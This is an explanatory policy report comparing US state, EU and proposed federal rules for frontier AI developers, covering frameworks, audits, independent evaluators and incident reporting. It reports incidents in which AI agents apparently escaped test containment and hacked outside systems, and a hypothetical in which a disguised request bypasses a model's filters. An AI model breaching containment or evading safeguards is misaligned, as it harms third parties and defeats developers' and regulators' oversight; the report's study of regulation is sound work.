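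SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights and the risks of internal use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its framework.

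Suppose Tarn, the invented developer from the start of this report, promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial with at least 40 novices before each release, while a rival promises only "appropriate testing". Both release a model after a trial with 20 novices. Tarn has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million, but its rival has arguably complied. Tarn's lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording next year, and the law allows the change if Tarn publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

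A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. To enforce a promise found only in the older document, a state would first have to show that the promise was part of the framework required by law.

California's law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had loosened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A large developer that does this to its legally required framework now breaks the law. The law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The $1 million fine is a weak deterrent, since it is 0.2% of annual revenue for even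 the smallest company that counts as large, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may matter more.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She proposed replacing it with something close to SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) repeats the accusation that she did this at the request of AI developers, but also reports that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed rewrite in March 2026.

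The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of California's language, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A court could read the New York wording as a demand for specifics. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and charges large developers for the office's costs. California has no comparable office, though its Office of Emergency Services collects the reports.

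Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the New York State Senate, evidently did not think this was enough, and in May 2026 he introduced two more bills. *S. 10456* (2026) would address vague promises by setting minimum standards for frameworks. *S. 10373* (2026) would have third parties verify that companies comply with the law.

Illinois became the first state to require such verification when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit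 report.

Such an audit can establish whether a company did what it promised. In 2024, outsiders learned only from Anthropic itself that it had missed a deadline and left basic techniques out of some tests. An auditor could find such lapses without the company disclosing them. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. Tarn's rival, which promised "appropriate testing", would easily pass.

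The states also differ on whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has none, while Illinois lets employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. These protections matter particularly for models that a company uses only internally, because employees may be the only people who know what those models have done.

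### A common standard for reports on internal use

All three laws require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York it needs the state's agreement. None of the laws specifies what a summary should contain, so summaries could range from a detailed argument to a brief reassurance.

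*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single reporting format that would satisfy California law, New York law and the European Union's Code of Practice. The format covers two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider who misuses one. For each threat, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity, the three factors METR used when it inspected four companies' internal agents. For a misbehaving model, the report might cover its hacking ability, its record in alignment tests and how much of its activity escapes monitoring. For an insider, it might cover what the model could help that person steal, how the company vets its staff and who can use the model without safeguards.

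They recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This is better than a fixed schedule. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for at least six weeks when it announced the model. On a three-month schedule, a company could start using such a model just after one summary and announce it before the next, so the state would learn about the risks of internal use too late to ask about them.

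The reports would generally cover only the most capable or highest-risk internal model, to limit the work. Information about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, because a public list of weak points would help anyone planning a theft. The format is still a proposal. It would let an official compare two companies' reports and see what one had left out, but it would not improve the companies' evidence.

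### What Massachusetts would add

The Massachusetts Senate passed its AI rules early on 24 July 2026 as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The evaluation requirements are in an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), and would include two that no other state has.

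First, a large developer would have to publish a risk report every 180 days on its released models and on any internal model that is materially more capable. The report would need enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. This would be a large change for the public, because California's legislators had decided to keep assessments of internal use confidential.

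Second, an outside evaluator would have to independently assess each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models, examine how far they can automate AI research, and review the latest risk report. It would have to state whether it disagreed with the company's overall assessment and whether the redactions were appropriate, and then publish its findings. The evaluator could therefore criticise a company for having too weak a framework, even if the company had followed it fully.

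METR did much of this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but only because Anthropic agreed. Under the amendment, a company could not delay a review because it expected a bad result. It could still redact trade secrets, so the public might see little more of the evidence than Anthropic allowed in METR's November assessment. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state also could not use the findings to halt development.

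The amendment requires evaluators to be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. But the company may pay them market rates if the state finds no other source of funds and the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The attorney general would therefore look into pooled funding and a licensing system, and could publish ratings of evaluators based partly on their record of finding problems, which might give them a reason to be strict.

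### Where the companies stood

Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents of SB 53. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Most of the public opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. A company can leave lobbying to its trade groups, so its absence from the lists does not show that it was neutral.

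By 2026 OpenAI had come to support modest state legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315 in Illinois, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work, as Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports.

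Anthropic called a proposed Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI wrote to the bill's negotiators and to State Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while legislators were considering the rules, according to Beale's *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (2026).

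OpenAI's position, known as "reverse federalism", is that states should build a national standard by passing matching laws instead of waiting for Congress to set one. This has partly happened. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three existing laws as "essentially a national framework", and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But if every later state has to match the earlier ones, none can require more than the first compromise did. Illinois, for example, could not have added audits if it had copied California's law.

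Anthropic's position also suits its interests. Its policy already commits it to publish a risk report every three to six months and to cover internal models, so the Massachusetts rules would create less new work for it than for its rivals. This gives some support to critics who see regulatory capture. But Anthropic would also lose some control, because Massachusetts would require outside reviews on a fixed schedule, and Anthropic's policy did not require one for its August Risk Report.

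### The case against state rules, and the replies

Companies and their lawyers most often complain about a patchwork of state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of such a patchwork. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". The complaint is weak when applied to the three existing laws, which define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. Their deadlines differ, but a company can meet them all by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Massachusetts would add real work, but a company could still satisfy every state at once.

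Supporters mostly agree that a federal law would be better, but do not want to wait for one. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, and Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Finegold made it at an Axios event in October. Even without federal pre-emption, each existing law lets a company meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

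The existing laws apply most duties, and all of their fines for breaking the disclosure rules, only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so fears about the burden on small firms have less force. The trade groups that wanted changes to SB 53 made the opposite complaint. They argued that the law should apply based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. This is a fair criticism of the revenue test, but it would be more persuasive if the groups had proposed extending the full duties to small developers without easing any for large ones. They also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct mistakes before any fine.

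Fowler compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI warns that these evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. But the amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the staff time evaluations take or from a company choosing to wait for the results.

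The better objection is that the rules may take effect before there are enough people to carry them out. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Massachusetts would require about three evaluations a year of every large developer, covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Companies could divide the work among several evaluators, but few organisations have the expertise. The timetable makes the shortage worse, because evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027 while the attorney general would have a year to decide who is qualified to do them.

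A later start or a longer interval would solve much of this problem while keeping independent evaluation. But if the requirement waited until the field was mature, companies would go on judging their own risks in the meantime, and evaluators would have little reason to expand until companies had to hire them. To help, the amendment has the attorney general provide money and other support to new evaluation groups, although part of the funding depends on future budgets.

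The proposal may not become law. The Massachusetts House passed its version of the economic bill by 148 votes to 2 with no rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. They were still negotiating in early December. Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators, but Governor Maura Healey, who left such rules out of her original plan, would also have to accept them. The bill dies with the session if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

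## The EU Code of Practice and the Commission's inquiries

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies as the American state laws, but its regulator can examine models directly, have them taken off the market and impose much larger fines. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests.

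### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the three American state laws. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

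- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Article 55 gives little detail about how to do any of this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

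If Tarn, the invented developer, had signed the Code and wanted to sell Tarn-4 in Europe, it would have to do the following.

- **Framework:** Tarn gives its full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must set measurable risk tiers.
- **Model report:** by the day of release, Tarn sends the AI Office its test results and its argument that the risk is acceptable. If it has a good reason, it can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 working days.
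- **Independent evaluation:** qualified outsiders also test Tarn-4. Tarn can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
- **Incident reports:** Tarn has 2 days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

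The exception for failed searches could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce. The five-day rule is stricter than California's law, which probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. If that attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July, five days after it identified its own agents as responsible.

Companies must also describe in their frameworks who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those managing it, and providing assurance that risk management works. Google's public framework names no committee or executive who approves a release. As a signatory, Google must explain to the AI Office how it allocates these responsibilities, but the Code requires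 companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office may therefore know who can stop a Gemini release even if the public does not.

Signatories also promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic made this promise in 2025 and, seven months later, dropped its own promise to pause. It could do both because the Code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike in a purely voluntary framework, the AI Office sees the criteria and can object that they do not satisfy the Act.

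### What signing gains a company

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's mandatory requirements. According to a European Commission press release, it spells out those requirements in more detail and makes it easier for developers to comply. A company that signs can cite the Code as its means of compliance, and the AI Office focuses on checking whether the company has followed it. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting fines.

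A company that does not sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom to choose its methods, but it has to do more work to justify them and can be less certain that the Commission will accept them.

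Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, IBM, Cohere and most of the leading American developers. No major Chinese developer had signed.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signing reflects its commitment to providing capable and secure models to Europeans |
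| Google | Signed, with reservations | The rules could slow European AI through departures from copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Signed | It welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | The other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright rules overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

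xAI's choice is odd, given its very low mark for reducing risks in the SaferAI study. It accepted the chapter that asks the most of a frontier developer and rejected the two that apply to ordinary ones. Its objection was mainly to the copyright rules, which suggests that safety duties were not the most expensive part of the Code for every company.

Meta's legal objection has some basis. Interim model reports and a five-day deadline appear nowhere in the Act, so the Code goes beyond its wording. But Article 55 is so general that any usable guidance would have to do the same, and Meta remained free to propose other ways of complying with the article.

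### Lobbying over the drafts

Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave the companies privileged access. Developers know best which tests are feasible, which was a practical reason to hold the workshops, but they also had the most to gain from weaker rules.

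Meta said in February that it would not sign the Code as then drafted, and Google called the draft a step in the wrong direction. In April the US government's mission to the EU urged the Commission to drop the approach. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and Mistral said a week later that it would sign the Code.

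The drafters changed the text over this period, for example by moving large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. Civil society groups objected to the move, while developers had wanted a shorter list. It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed, because some of the experts also thought the Code should concentrate on the most severe harms. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final version kept independent evaluation and deadlines for reporting incidents.

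### The Commission's powers

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press notes.

- **Demand information:** a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine for that alone.
- **Evaluate a model:** the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to source code.
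- **Require changes:** it can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Impose fines:** the maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover rather than €15 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission's power to restrict a model may worry companies more than either fine, because losing European customers for several months could cost them more than 3% of turnover.

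How well the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. That is a small team, given how long METR took to study a single question at Anthropic. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute.

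A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also helps the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Wijk co-wrote the outside review of the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI set, whereas the Commission can require answers.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

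The Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In late August the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 AI companies, some of them Chinese. Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this in a Reuters interview published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The article mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to AI uses the Act bans, not to the duties of general-purpose developers.

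The Commission did not name the companies it had contacted. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some developers out of its requests when it was already in close dialogue with them. That saves effort, but it means the Commission relied on voluntary answers from companies it could have compelled to reply.

With OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntary answers turned out not to be enough. The AI Office judged the documents they had handed over insufficient and sent both formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from Euronews. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to answer three:

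1. What are all the instances in which your models have breached containment?
2. Was the EU affected?
3. What have you changed in your risk assessment and your safety and security practices as a result?

The first question is the most useful because it covers incidents the companies have not disclosed. The panel's experts had told Virkkunen they worried that many incidents go unreported. The question is also broader than Anthropic's first search, which missed an incident, and the outside review at OpenAI, which mainly covered one week in July.

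The Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of these questions, although Google and Meta had similar incidents and have published far less about them. If regulators pursue the companies that disclose most, others will have a reason to disclose less. The Commission could avoid this by asking every developer with a model in this class the same three questions.

Some news reports in October called the requests an investigation, but the Commission had not formally opened one. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the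 Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company is still using for research and development before release. On a plain reading, a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act for that model, whatever the results.

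Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays these remarks and the Commission's reply. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

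The comparison is a good argument about what the law should be, but a weaker one about what it is. Under the Act, a model reaches the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server has affected a business in the market, but nobody has supplied the agent to anyone. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but that does not obviously help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents were meant to stay inside it.

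The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

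This argument is strongest if the tested model counts as one the company had already released. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. If OpenAI's unreleased research model came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the test happened after release. If it came from a new run, it would be much harder to argue that the exemption does not apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and the answer could differ between Anthropic's incidents, which involved several models.

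A company that fears a fine might run fewer tests with the safeguards off, or examine the results less closely. But the Commission could punish poor containment without discouraging tests that stay contained. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Act would also do little about a company's most capable models while only its staff can use them.

The companies could also object that the attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's known incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, but a fine for conduct in July would invite a challenge in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it. A fine would be easier to defend for failures that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that a company did not update, or for OpenAI's escape of 20 September. A fine for an incomplete answer to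 the October questions would be easier still to defend, because the Commission would not have to prove that the Act covered the test.

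## What the companies ask of Washington, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each published a plan for how the US government should oversee frontier AI. Anthropic's was among the strictest, and called for a federal agency that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model than the main bill already before the House of Representatives would.

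### Who would test, block and audit

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy papers of five companies. Microsoft's paper dates from 2023. The table gives the answers to four questions.

| Company | Who tests | Who may block a release | Who audits the company | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators and a new federal agency | The agency | Independent assessors, perhaps assigned at random | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strict |
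| OpenAI | CAISI | Not addressed | Independent auditors | Lead towards a national standard |
| Google | The developer, which certifies its model to an industry-funded body | Nobody at their own discretion | Established audit firms | No explicit position |
| Meta | The government, which gets partly trained models | Nobody | Not mentioned | No position listed |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A licensing agency | No separate audit | No position listed |

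Anthropic published its proposals in June. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models, hire external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* identifies the four risks of concern as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

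OpenAI had published a federal blueprint eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI specified pre-emption of state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess it. A law that settled pre-emption first could remove state rules years before the federal ones worked. OpenAI also supports matching state laws ("reverse federalism"), which would at least leave some rules in place in the meantime.

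Google wants a new body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify their own models to it before releasing any that were significantly more capable than the last. At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own stated process, which is roughly what Illinois will require.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could end the US's lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This way, officials might learn about a dangerous ability earlier than they would from a test just before launch, but they would have no power to act on it.

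Microsoft's old proposal is in some ways the toughest of the five. It would have required a licence to deploy a highly capable model and another for the data centres that train such models. The only update Pielemeier and colleagues note is a complaint from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that the current patchwork amounts to "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

The companies differ most on whether an outside body should be able to block a model's release. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Pielemeier and colleagues find this power clearly stated only in Anthropic's and Microsoft's papers. If they are right, most of the companies' plans would give the government more information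 but still leave companies to decide whether to release a model.

### Amodei's November outline

On 30 November Amodei added to Anthropic's requests by outlining legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

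The June framework mostly covered releases. A power over training would also cover models that only a company's own staff use, and those models matter most for automated research. Anthropic meant its own training delay as a first step in the same direction.

One of the five principles already had some official support because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline as a whole had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". It is also only an outline, and Anthropic's June proposals changed a good deal by the time the company turned them into a bill.

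### The FRONTIER Act and the leaked draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts at 269 pages. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors went from that draft to a bill in only seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

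The leaked draft is 37 pages long and dated 29 September. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished document with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and several penalties and time limits left blank or in brackets. Anthropic's name does not appear in it. But Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

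Both bills would put the Commerce Department in charge and define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act terms below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $50 million, plus at least $1 billion of AI spending, in three years | Over $500 million |
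| Revenue test for outside evaluation | Over $5 billion, plus at least $10 billion of AI spending, in three years | No higher test reported |
| Evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| How often they report | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
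| State laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| Commerce's power to set standards | For frameworks and evaluators | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

**Standards for evaluators.** To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator has to submit its methods and benchmarks, and Commerce has to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The licensed evaluator then judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. It loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives evaluators a strong reason to be strict, although the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits.

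The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weakness because an evaluator who thinks a model might cure several diseases could approve a level of danger that most people would refuse. Experts on biological weapons also have no special skill at estimating the benefits.

In the leaked draft, evaluators certify their own competence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This seems right if developers choose their own evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic's June framework had suggested, would have removed much of the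 problem even without licences.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and hold a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

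Critics also object that the draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which makes the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary a fast way to use this power.

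Both bills would pre-empt the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI but leave alone state rules on matters such as child safety. In return, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports. They could also sue under the federal law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of any of the three state laws.

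The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause covers all AI developers, while most of its duties cover only those that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A developer below that line would have to publish a short report on any new model that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but might otherwise have no duties on these subjects. The leaked draft goes further and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

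**Updating the rules.** The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and would allow it to tighten them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill for this kind of flexibility, pointing out that it licenses evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. However, the department could raise but not lower the thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

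The leaked draft's lower threshold would hold up better against that kind of progress. But the draft is the more rigid of the two in most other respects, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

### One dangerous model under both bills

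Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has trained Tarn-5 with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and put it on sale. Tarn has earned $6 billion over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI, so both bills apply in full. On 1 March, its outside evaluator discovers that a simply disguised request gets past the model's filters, and that the model then guides novices through making a deadly virus. Tarn thinks the evaluator is exaggerating and refuses to withdraw the model.

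| Date | FRONTIER Act | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 March | The evaluator refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce | The evaluator reports the risk to Commerce |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and Tarn must stop | Commerce starts preparing its case; Tarn-5 stays on sale |
| 8 March | Tarn asks for a hearing | Tarn-5 stays on sale |
| By 7 April | The Secretary rules on Tarn's objections | Depends on the court |
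| By 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order lasting 90 days, or the suspension ends | Depends on the court |
| Afterwards | Tarn can challenge the final order in court | If Commerce wins, a 45-day suspension begins |

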